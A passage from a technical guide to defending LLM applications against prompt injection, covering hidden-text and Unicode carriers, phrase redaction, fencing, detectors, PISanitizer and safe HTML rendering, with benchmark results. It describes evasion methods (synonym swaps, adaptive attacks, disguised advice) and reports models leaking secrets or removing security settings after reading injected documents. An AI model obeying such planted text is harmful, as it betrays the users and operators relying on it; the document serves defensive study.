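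1. **Keep only what a browser would display.** The program parses the HTML and discards hidden elements with their text, along with comments, metadata, scripts and styles. The white sentence and the comment disappear. This step comes first because it relies on the styling, which plain text no longer contains.
2. **Normalise the Unicode.** The program deletes format characters and replaces look-alikes with Latin letters. The part number now matches the buyer's catalogue, and the small print returns to its plain wording.
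3. **Redact matched phrases.** The program compares the text with a list of patterns and replaces each match with a visible marker. It now recognises the small print, which it would have missed before step 2. The polite request matches nothing and stays.
4. **Fence the result as data.** The program deletes anything in the text that looks like one of its own fence markers, including the imitation on the last line. It then places real markers before and after the text. A line in the system prompt tells the model that the fenced block is untrusted and that it must not follow instructions inside.

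The model receives the correct price and part number, a redaction marker in place of the small print, and the polite request, all inside the fence. Barach measured a cleaning time of 0.145 milliseconds for documents averaging 462 characters. The markers and the line in the system prompt add about 55 tokens.

Deleting fence markers carries the same risk as deleting tag characters. If an attacker puts one imitation marker inside another, deleting the inner one could join the two halves of the outer one. The program should therefore repeat the deletion until the text stops changing.

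Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes another cleaning routine whose order matters. It makes control characters visible, deletes directional marks and then zero-width characters, and labels lines that imitate a system or user message. Finally, it inserts a zero-width character before any line of backticks, so that the document cannot close a code block that the application has opened. If a later component normalised the text again, it would delete that character and undo the protection. As Metere describes it, the first step exempts only tabs, so it would also replace line breaks and leave the line-based rules with a single long line to examine.

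### What the filters miss

Barach tested ResumeShield on 104 synthetic CVs, 72 of which contained an injection. The injections used nine carriers and were worded either as documented phrases or as paraphrases that avoid the pattern list. An attack counted as successful if the screening program followed the injected instruction, raised the candidate's score by more than 10 points out of 100, or promoted the candidate to the top category.

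| Stages in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Phrase redaction only | 61.1% |
| Removal of undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All three filtering stages | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| All four stages | 0% |

The 33.3% corresponds to the three of the nine carriers that survive the removal of undisplayed content: zero-width characters, look-alikes and plain visible text. Half of the injections in those carriers used paraphrases, which matches the 16.7% that remained after all three filters. The filters removed hidden text and the listed phrases, but left paraphrases that were visible once they had repaired the characters.

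The zeros for the fence are much weaker evidence because Barach did not use a language model for these tests. The screening program was a simulation that always follows instructions outside the fence and never follows those inside it, so the fence was certain to succeed. Barach acknowledges that a fence will be only partly effective with a real model. The first version also does not support PDF or Word files.

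Khan and P wrote a sanitiser using only four families of attack and fixed its code before seeing results for any others. On the fine-tuned Laya model, it reduced the success rate of known injection sentences and leaked option names from 22.9% to 6.5%. For new sentences, the rate fell only from 36.8% to 27.0%. The sanitiser did not change accuracy on clean text.

A broader sanitiser, written with all the attack families in mind, reduced the success rate of new sentences to 15.5% and the damage from new Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. Invisible and look-alike characters are limited in number, so developers can write rules for most of them, whereas an attacker can reword a sentence indefinitely. Laya chooses from a list and writes no text, so these rates do not predict how often a purchasing assistant would obey an injection. The gap between results on known and new wording is still a good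 reason to distrust a sanitiser tested only on familiar attacks.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. With the narrower sanitiser, the average new attack string succeeded in 18.3% of cases. An attacker who could try 34 strings on each item and keep the best would have succeeded in 84.2%. A supplier who uploads only once and cannot see the result cannot search this way, but one who can run a copy of the pipeline could.

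### OpenRAG-Soc: results by carrier

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) introduced OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark that tests cleaning in a complete retrieval pipeline. It has 6,200 pages that imitate social-media posts, with 980 to 1,330 for each of five carriers. The injected text is visible in about half of the pages. Each page has a control version without an attack, and about 200 further pages cover text in PDFs and SVG images.

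The pipeline retrieves five chunks for each question. Guo and Wei used keyword and embedding retrievers with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The prompt told the models not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. The attack success rate was the share of questions for which an automatic checker detected that the model had followed one anyway. On 1,200 answers also labelled by people, the checker found 89% of the successful attacks, and 92% of the attacks it flagged were real.

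| Carrier | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen CSS | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitisation reduced the average from 24.9% to 13.1% but did almost nothing against zero-width characters. Normalisation worked against those characters but did little otherwise. Alt text was an effective carrier here but produced no successes for Verma and Yadav, so an operator should not rank carriers by a single study. ARIA labels were the least effective carrier before cleaning, and neither kind of cleaning helped much against them. Guo and Wei used DOMPurify, which keeps ARIA attributes by default. That could explain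 the result, but they do not list their settings.

The fall to 4.7% depended on a third defence, in which the application required a citation for every sentence of the answer and regenerated any sentence that lacked one. This rule probably accounts for most of the fall in the success rate for hidden spans, from 12.3% with sanitisation alone to 5.0% with all defences, because normalisation had little effect on them. It would also explain the drop for ARIA labels. Guo and Wei do not give success rates by carrier for sanitisation and normalisation combined, so the citation rule's exact contribution is unclear. An operator who adopts only the two cleaning steps would probably see a higher rate than 4.7%.

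Cleaning added little delay. The median time per question was 1,005 milliseconds without defences. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds (3.1%) and normalisation added 5. For the slowest 5% of questions, sanitisation added at least 154 milliseconds.

Guo and Wei also ran the pipeline on 2,350 real blog posts, forum pages and product documents, first with the original attacks and then with an adaptive set designed to get past the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences, from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitisation and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. The ranking of the defences stayed the same. However, the attackers had not seen the system's prompts, and the models are small or old by current standards. The relative effect of each defence is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

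Of the attacks that still succeeded after cleaning, 49% were visible instructions in the body of the page, which sanitisation cannot remove because it keeps visible text by design. Another 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters inside code samples, where normalisation can miss them. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the injected task, so following the instruction looked like answering the question. The citation rule was the most effective defence against visible instructions and reduced their success by 78%.

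### What cleaning destroys

Each cleaning rule can also remove something the user needs. A quotation may give a pump's dimensions only in the alt text of a drawing. If the pipeline deletes alt text and does not give the model the image, the assistant cannot answer a question about the pump's size. Keeping the description in a labelled field, as Patitas does, preserves the information but also leaves a place where an attacker can put instructions. Alt text is easier to preserve for people who use screen readers, because the application can clean a copy for the model and leave the original document intact.

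Cleaning can damage legitimate text. NFKC normalisation turns a superscript digit into an ordinary one, so an order for 10³ washers becomes an order for 103. Deleting every format character removes the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling uses within words. AWS notes that deleting tag characters turns some flag emojis, such as Scotland's, into plain black flags. Collapsing repeated spaces can merge the columns of a price table or remove the indentation that Python code depends on.

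Code is the hardest case to clean, because strict cleaning can break a program, while anything more lenient can leave text that carries hidden instructions. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for coding assistants, edits only the model's copy of the code and leaves the source files unchanged. Its stricter mode can also remove comments and replace text strings, but it parses the edited code again and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax.

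Phrase redaction can damage documents that merely discuss prompt injection, such as the tutorials that caused false alarms for Khodayari and colleagues. Google had the same problem with research papers and security articles. A security training supplier might quote typical injection phrases in a course outline. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* also raised false alarms on 50 harmless synthetic texts, with two each for Hebrew policy text, code blocks and numbered tutorials.

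In OpenRAG-Soc, sanitisation and normalisation together caused a small average drop in performance. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points, and a standard score for how highly the retriever ranked relevant passages fell from 0.462 to 0.450. These averages would barely change if cleaning made one quantity in a long quotation wrong, so an operator should separately compare the numbers and part numbers before and after cleaning.

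A record of removals lets people find and correct such errors. ResumeShield leaves a marker where it redacts a phrase, but its first two stages delete text without one. A useful log would identify the original file and record the removed text, its location and the rule that removed it. The buyer could then see that a missing warranty clause had been in a hidden section, and ask the supplier about it. Developers need to build this record themselves. DOMPurify lists what it has removed, but Cure53 warns against using that list for security decisions.

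The log can also reveal attacks. In Barach's tests, the detectors flagged all 64 CVs that concealed or disguised an injection, including those with paraphrased wording. They missed four of the eight CVs with the injection in plain visible text. Hidden text is unusual in a CV, but *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that most hidden text in README files was benign. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. The log will contain the attacker's text, so anyone who asks a model to summarise the log should treat it as another untrusted document.

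## Marking and detecting instructions in document text

The example quotation's visible, polite request to the assistant passed every cleaning filter. The pipeline can still mark the whole document as untrusted, so the model can distinguish it from the buyer's request. It can also run a detector over the text, or delete the words that seem to be steering a model.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Typical error |
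|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | The document text and the system prompt | The same text, marked as untrusted | Extra tokens | The model follows the instruction anyway |
| Pattern rules | Text | Match or no match | Very little computation | Misses new wording |
| Trained classifier | A passage, often of up to 512 tokens | A score from 0 to 1 | One run of a small model per passage | Misses attacks in unfamiliar kinds of text, or flags harmless text |
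| Language-model judge | A passage, sometimes with the user's request | Yes or no, or a score | One call to a larger model per passage | Misses attacks that its prompt does not ask about |
| PISanitizer | The whole document | The document without the suspect tokens | About 1.8 seconds for a long document | Leaves some instructions in place and deletes some harmless words |

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes the untrusted text and the system prompt together. Microsoft, which developed the method, described three versions in a 2025 post:

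- **Delimiting** puts a randomised marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character between the words throughout the document.
- **Encoding** rewrites the document in a scheme such as Base64, which the model can decode.

With spotlighting, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marked text, as it does with Barach's fence, a form of delimiting. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes wrapping each tool result separately as it arrives, so a file fetched halfway through a task also gets markers. Spotlighting needs no second model and no training.

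*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% in the first tests, in 2024. The inventors of spotlighting warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking can imitate it, so Microsoft randomises the delimiter.

Later results for delimiting are much weaker. In tests of tool-using models, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found that delimiting reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% for gpt-oss-120b, from 29.8% to 25.1% for Qwen3 32B and from 22.2% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Repeating the user's request worked better for all three (14.8%, 16.9% and 11.8%), but lengthened the prompt. An operator therefore cannot assume that the 2% figure will hold on another system. The weaker results do not show that spotlighting has become less effective, because the two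 sets of tests used different models and attacks.

### How far pattern rules generalise

A pattern rule looks for fixed wording or a fixed form, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Munirathinam tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that were not used to write the rules. The rules caught 63% of the attacks overall, including about 92% of explicit commands to override instructions and 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 37% of subtle injections, which read like ordinary requests, as the polite line in the quotation does.

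The sanitiser that Khan and P tested on their fine-tuned model, described earlier, likewise worked far better on known injections than on new sentences. The gap was similar on the original model, where the sanitiser reduced the success of the injection families used to write its rules by 82%, but reduced the success of new sentences by only 26%. This suggests that the rules cause the gap. On the fine-tuned model, even their broader sanitiser did nothing against injections that disguised telltale words with digits and symbols.

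Khan and P also trained the model itself on attacks from the same known families. This generalised much better to new sentences, cutting their success rate from 33.4% to 3.4%, so training seems to capture something about injected sentences that a list of phrases does not. It did little against new Unicode tricks and filler text, where the rate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. An attacker who could try 34 strings on each item and keep the best still succeeded in 58% of cases.

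Attackers can also study a detector's rules and reword their attacks to evade it. One prompt-shield detector compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms from a public list. It caught 19 of 20 attacks in their original wording. When Munirathinam replaced the listed words with synonyms that were not on the list, the detector caught none.

A further test used 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained an injection. Prompt-shield's rules and two other detectors together caught 22 of the 30 injections and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. One of those two detectors looks for abrupt changes in writing style. It had a perfect score on an earlier test set, where the injections were in capital letters. In this test, the injections had the same businesslike tone as the surrounding text, and the detector caught none of them on its own.

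### Thresholds and base rates

Most classifiers return a score, and the application flags a text $x$ if its score $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Two rates describe the result:

$$D(\tau)=P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid \text{attack}), \qquad F(\tau)=P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid \text{harmless}).$$

$D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, so the operator catches more attacks by accepting more false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector can do well on general accuracy measures and still block too many legitimate requests to be usable.

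The number of false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is malicious and the detector has a false-positive rate of 2%. Among 10,000 uploads, it flags about 2% of the 9,999 harmless files, or 200 files. There are therefore about 200 false alarms for each real attack present. If the detector catches 80% of attacks, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

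$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+200}\approx 0.4\%.$$

The detector in this example correctly passes 98% of harmless files, yet a reviewer would open roughly 250 of them for each attack found. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce ten false alarms per attack present, and a rate of 0.01% would produce one. Establishing rates this low requires a large test. If a detector flagged none of 30,000 harmless files, the result would only just support a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence.

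Long documents make the problem worse because many classifiers read only a few hundred tokens at a time. The application has to split the text into windows, and it usually flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. If each of $N$ windows has a false-positive rate $p$ and the errors are independent, the rate for the document is $1-(1-p)^N$. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about one in 40,000. Errors in overlapping windows are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme. An operator should still set the threshold using whole documents, not short passages.

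A threshold may also not suit other kinds of text. Khan and P chose thresholds for several checks that flag suspicious answers, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. On an unfamiliar task and in other languages, the checks wrongly flagged 8% to 18% of clean items.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on examples of injections and harmless text can recognise some wording that no rule lists. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 such classifiers. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and ran the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

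The detection rates below are for thresholds that gave each detector 1% false positives on the same benchmark. The first column of figures uses the default threshold.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
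| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A detector's good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will do on another. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. That data also included, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so having seen the attacks in another form did not help. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on similar tool outputs, and its training data contained no attacks copied from either benchmark.

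A supplier's quotation is more like BIPIA's emails and tables than like a short database record. On BIPIA, only PIGuard caught more than 57.2% of the attacks, and instructions unrelated to the user's task were especially hard to catch. Horizon-Labs could therefore perform worse on uploads than its results with agents suggest. A better way to choose a detector would be to test each one on a sample of the company's own quotations, with known attacks inserted. All the attacks in Liu's study were fixed in advance, so detection rates would be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

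In Liu's tests, detectors' false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change, and at its default threshold it would have interrupted 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of almost 1%. Formatting accounts for some of the false alarms. Removing markup from README files cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%, which is a practical reason to clean a document before running a detector on it.

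Documents that discuss attacks are even harder to classify correctly. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.3% of Liu's ordinary text, but in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) it flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quoted or described attacks. A simpler classifier based on surface text features flagged 51.9% of the same documents. A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on the mix of documents it is tested on.

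*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examined whether a better threshold could solve the problem of false alarms. It trained three classifiers and measured them with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. One scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless security-related texts from public sources. No threshold gave any of the three both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those texts. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the public texts. These texts were chosen as a stress test, so the rates do not predict false alarms on normal uploads. More ordinary material can also trigger false alarms. A classifier based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, which is a concern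 for anyone who reviews contracts.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language-model judge answers a question about the text, such as whether it is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not request. Liu tested two judges, based on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave them the user's request along with each tool output. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers. On BIPIA, they caught 14.9% and 8.3%. The prompt asked about actions, and the Qwen judge caught 1% of instructions that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so the prompt may have caused some of these failures.

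In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) got a much better result by asking a judge a narrower question. They gave an agent an invented secret and asked it to summarise web pages that tried to make it send the secret to an outsider. GPT-4o, an older model, never leaked the secret when the attacks were openly worded. When they presented the same leak as a routine technical step, such as filling in a required field, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with the two most effective wordings. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5% of trials.

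Rahman and Kim then added a separate detection pass. They asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, record or transmit a secret. It flagged the attack in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had followed most of these attacks when asked to summarise the page.

The judge succeeded partly because Rahman and Kim had tailored its prompt to the attacks, so they call the result an upper bound. When they gave GPT-4o, as the working model, a policy listing the same forbidden behaviours, its leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero. But when they removed a catch-all phrase from the policy and kept the specific behaviours, the rate rose to 48.8%. The prompt for a judge in the purchasing assistant would therefore need to cover biased recommendations as well as leaks, and each broadening of the prompt could cause more false alarms.

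Judges do worse when they have to find and delete the instruction in a longer text. PromptArmor uses a language model to do this, and in *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), models still followed 66.3% of injections after it had filtered the text, more than with either keyword rules or a small classifier. A judge also adds a model call for each passage, which costs more than a small classifier and can time out.

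### PISanitizer: finding the words that steer a model

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate model follow any instruction in the document, which is the opposite of training a model to ignore injections. It then locates the instruction using that model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one.

1. The program gives the document to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to do whatever the text says. The model generates a single token, which the user never sees.
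2. For each document token $k$, the program averages the attention weights $a_k^{lh}$ over the $H$ attention heads in each layer $l$, and keeps the highest layer average: $s_k=\max_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_k^{lh}$.
3. It smooths these scores along the text and joins nearby peaks into groups, because an instruction usually consists of consecutive words.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the process up to five times, in case the document contains several instructions.

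The assistant's own model then receives the remaining text. This design creates a dilemma for the attacker, because an instruction that a model follows more readily should also attract more attention and be easier to find.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six kinds of long-document task. Attacks succeeded in 27% to 100% of cases without a defence, and in no more than 4% with PISanitizer. It removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were part of an injection. It deleted an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents, which is very little for a summary but could include a digit in a price. Performance dropped most on code completion, where scores under attack with PISanitizer ranged from 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.42 for clean documents.

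Other detectors performed poorly on the same long documents. Meta's PromptGuard missed between 50% and 99% of the documents containing an injection, depending on the task, while DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every document, including the clean ones.

Geng and colleagues also tested six adaptive attacks on their own method, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. *PIArena* (2026), a later comparison, found that a standard attack succeeded against PISanitizer in 4% of cases and a plainly worded one in 11%, but an attack strategy that adapted to the defence succeeded in 86%. The dilemma holds only if the words that steer the assistant during the user's task also attract attention when the small model searches for instructions to follow. Attackers have good reason to search for wording that steers the assistant without attracting that attention.

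### Advice that does not look like an attack

In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) tested an instruction with even fewer signs for a detector to find. A coding agent using GPT-5.1 had to edit a server's security settings. A document it consulted claimed that a quantum-resistant encryption method caused connection failures with older clients, and recommended a conventional setting until this was fixed. The note did not tell the agent to ignore its instructions, and an engineer could have written it in good faith.

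The agent removed the quantum-resistant protection in all 40 trials with the note and in none of the 40 trials with a neutral document. A published injection detector scored the note at about 0.000 and an openly worded attack at 1.0000, and all 40 harmful edits went ahead with the detector running. When the request was worded openly, the agent refused it in all 20 trials.

Other defences did better against the same note. Han reports that a method based on marking untrusted text blocked 15 of the 40 edits, and that an experimental stand-in for separating instructions from data blocked all 40. Claude Sonnet 5 never made the edit in 30 trials, even without a defence. The result is evidence against relying on detectors that recognise the style of an attack, but it does not show that every defence would fail.

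A supplier with high delivery charges could use the same approach by including advice to compare bids on unit price alone. An honest supplier might give identical advice, so the assistant could not tell from the wording whether it was an attack. It would also need to know what the buyer had asked it to compare.

Such a detector has nothing to find in a false claim that contains no advice, like those in the altered PDF and Office files described earlier. But such claims do not always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

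### The case for and against relying on a detector

Detectors are useful because most attacks are not this careful. Google's scans found mainly crude attempts on the open web, and prompt-shield's rules caught about nine in ten explicit commands with very little computation. A classifier can reduce the danger further. In the same tests that showed delimiting to be weak, one lowered the attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b from 26.5% to 4.1%. It also lowered the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack, from 61.9% to 39.2%, so the choice of classifier and threshold matters a great deal.

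The case against relying on detectors is that their scores are statistical judgements about text that an attacker can rewrite. Someone with a copy of a public detector can keep revising a document until it passes. Microsoft sells its own detector, Prompt Shields, but classes it as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Microsoft describes guaranteed detection as an open research challenge and designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through.

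These positions conflict only if the application treats a low score as proof of safety. A high score is a good reason to hold a quotation for review, or to let the assistant summarise it without access to the rival bids. But the application should not give the assistant more access because of a low score than it would have without the check.

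## Displaying model output without running scripts

A detector may correctly pass a quotation that contains no instructions for the model, but an HTML tag in the quotation can still reach the buyer's browser. Whether the tag does harm there depends on how the application builds the page.

### Two routes from the file to the browser

On the direct route, the application displays parts of the upload without involving the model, and whoever wrote the file chose all the text in them. A list of uploads shows the file name, a preview panel shows the document, and the title and author may appear beside it.

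Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, has had flaws at several of these points. Vulners' *CVE-2026-26192 Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored XSS via iFrame in citations model* describes one in the view that shows an answer's sources. An attacker could edit the chat history to set a property in a document's metadata that made the interface treat the document's contents as HTML. Corgea's *Open WebUI* reports another in the preview of Markdown files. The interface used a drawing library at its "loose" security level to turn a text description of a diagram into an SVG image, then inserted the image's code into the page.

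SVG images are XML files that can contain scripts. Browsers run these scripts when someone opens the file directly, but not when a page shows it through an ordinary image tag. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026), Open WebUI determined the type of some profile pictures from the file extension and ignored the type the server declared, so SVG files got past its check. The application then served them from its own web address, where a script could act with the viewer's login. Version 0.9.5 fixed this.

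On the indirect route, the model repeats markup from the document in its answer. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually passes the attacker's text to a page that was already displaying text unsafely, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Any script in that markup may run as soon as the answer appears. If the application saves the answer in a report, a ticket or the chat history, the script can also run later for other readers.

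The main example is a flaw in DeepSeek's chat page. The prompt contained Base64-encoded markup and asked the model to decode it. The model did so, and the page ran the decoded markup. A filter that searched the prompt for tags would have found none, and it would also miss tags encoded this way in a document.

### Why the page should not trust the model

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, calls this weakness "improper output handling". Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the answer, and so can indirectly add content to a page that displays answers unchecked. Forbidding HTML in the system prompt may make markup rarer, but the model can still produce it.

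OWASP also recommends encoding text to suit where it will appear. Between two tags, replacing the less-than sign and the ampersand with character references is enough. Inside a quoted attribute, the page must also replace quotation marks, or a file name placed there could close the attribute and add another. Link addresses need a separate check because encoding leaves the `javascript:` scheme intact, and that scheme makes the browser run the rest of the address as code.

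Developers can also give the model less reason to write markup. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) suggests having the model answer in a fixed format such as JSON. The purchasing assistant could return the supplier, the price and a comment as separate fields, and the application would add the formatting. Each field might still contain a tag, so the page has to escape every field.

### One tag, four designs

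Suppose the answer contains `Pump<script>/* test */</script> £825`, copied from the quotation. The script contains only a comment, so it does nothing even if it runs. The table shows what the browser receives from each of four designs. The last column shows how each design handles a Markdown link with a `javascript:` address if the converter does not check addresses.

| Design | Result for the tag | Result for the Markdown link |
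|---|---|---|
| Escape everything | `Pump&lt;script&gt;/* test */&lt;/script&gt; £825` | The notation, as plain text |
| Convert Markdown, with raw HTML allowed | `<p>Pump<script>/* test */</script> £825</p>` | A link that runs script when clicked |
| Sanitise, then convert Markdown | `<p>Pump £825</p>` | A link that runs script when clicked |
| Convert Markdown, then sanitise | `<p>Pump £825</p>` | A link without the script address |

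With plain escaping, the buyer sees the tag's characters on the page. This is the safest design for text that needs no formatting. But it also displays the model's headings and tables as raw Markdown, so chat interfaces usually convert the Markdown to HTML.

Markdown allows HTML within the text, and many converters pass it through unchanged. Marked, a JavaScript converter, comes with a warning to developers that it does not sanitise its output. *Sanitizing HTML Output* gives the same warning about Python-Markdown. *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, written for the TYPO3 content-management system, notes that a common PHP converter allows raw HTML by default.

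The browser runs the script in the second design if the server includes it in the initial page. If the page's own code inserts the answer later through the `innerHTML` property, the browser doesn't run script elements, but it still runs scripts attached to other elements, such as the error handler of an image that fails to load. A developer who tests a chat page only with a script tag could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

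The third design removes the test tag but misses the link, which is still only brackets and words when the sanitiser runs. The converter then turns it into HTML, and nothing checks the result. michelf.ca's *Markdown and XSS* gives another example, in which an HTML link continues onto a second line that begins with a greater-than sign. The sanitiser treats that sign as the end of the tag and finds nothing wrong. The converter then removes the sign because it marks a quotation in Markdown, and the two halves of the tag join into a working script link. Sanitising first can also break legitimate Markdown.

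The fourth design works because the sanitiser checks the HTML that the browser will receive. Another converter, markdown-it, instead turns off raw HTML by default and rejects `javascript:` and several other kinds of address. Its documentation describes the output as safe without a sanitiser. If a converter does not check addresses, turning off raw HTML still leaves links that can run scripts.

Changing HTML after sanitising it can undo the sanitiser's work, as DOMPurify's documentation warns. Sonar's *mXSS Explained* calls this mistake "desanitization". GitLab recorded a related flaw in its Markdown renderer, which is separate from its AI assistant. The fix for an earlier flaw still allowed a quotation mark inside a link. When the software later redacted part of the link, the quotation mark broke the surrounding HTML and let an attacker add markup.

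### When the sanitiser and the browser read HTML differently

An allowlist sanitiser parses the HTML into a tree of elements, removes whatever is not on its list, and usually writes the tree out again as text. The browser then parses that text. If the sanitiser and the browser follow different parsing rules, the browser can build a tree that the sanitiser never checked.

A sanitiser might allow the tags `math`, for formulas, and `iframe`, for embedded pages. In ordinary HTML, everything inside an `iframe` counts as text, so the sanitiser may leave an image tag there unchanged. Inside `math`, however, the browser applies the rules for formulas and gives `iframe` no special meaning. When the browser reaches the image tag, it closes both elements and creates a real image, along with any script attached to it.

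In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, Klein and Johns (2024) measured how common such failures are. They generated 12 million HTML fragments that are hard to parse, ran them through 11 server-side sanitisers written in five programming languages, and loaded the results in three browser engines. Scripts got past nine of the sanitisers, including six with their default settings. In 19,843 cases, the original fragment was harmless and ran script only after a sanitiser had rewritten it.

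The two sanitisers that blocked the scripts, sanitize-html and loofah, did not parse HTML accurately. Klein and Johns scored how closely each sanitiser's tree matched the browser's, with 1 as a perfect match. In Chrome, sanitize-html scored 0.39 and loofah 0.22. The Ruby sanitiser rgrove/sanitize scored 0.94, yet scripts got past it under permissive settings. A sanitiser can misread HTML and still be safe if it deletes enough, but users then lose harmless content. The tested versions date from about 2023, and developers have since fixed many of the flaws, so the study is better evidence of how sanitisers fail than of which one to choose today.

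Klein and Johns's results for DOMPurify show why updates matter. At default settings, an older release running on an older HTML parser let 31 fragments run script, while a newer release with a newer parser let none through. With the newer release and parser, 341 fragments still ran script when the researchers allowed all the tags and attributes that their generator used.

Browsers now offer the HTML Sanitizer API, which avoids the second parse. The page passes the untrusted text to a method called `setHTML`, and the browser parses, sanitises and inserts it in one operation. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* adds that the browser can take into account where the text will go. This helps because the meaning of a tag depends on its surroundings (a table cell belongs in a table, for instance), and a sanitiser that receives only text has to rely on a guess about them.

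Firefox 148 added the API in February 2026. web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* also lists support in Chrome 146 and Edge 146, but none in Safari, where developers can use DOMPurify instead. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* recommends combining the API with Trusted Types, a browser feature that controls how code may insert HTML. A site can then allow `setHTML` and block the unsafe methods, so a developer who forgets to sanitise gets an error instead of creating a vulnerability.

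A sanitiser that works perfectly still lets through everything on its allowlist. DOMPurify allows forms, links and images by default, so an answer could display a fake login form. An assistant's answers rarely need more than paragraphs, lists, tables, emphasis, code and links, so a developer can shorten the allowlist to match. Leaving out images also removes one way to leak data without a script.

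### Restrictions that the browser enforces

A content security policy (CSP) limits the damage if markup gets past the sanitiser. The server sends the policy with the page, listing the sources the browser may use for scripts, images and other content. In one common strict policy, the server gives each legitimate script a random code that changes every time the page loads. The browser won't run scripts that lack the code or scripts written inside attributes. The test tag from the quotation would reach the page, but its script would not run.

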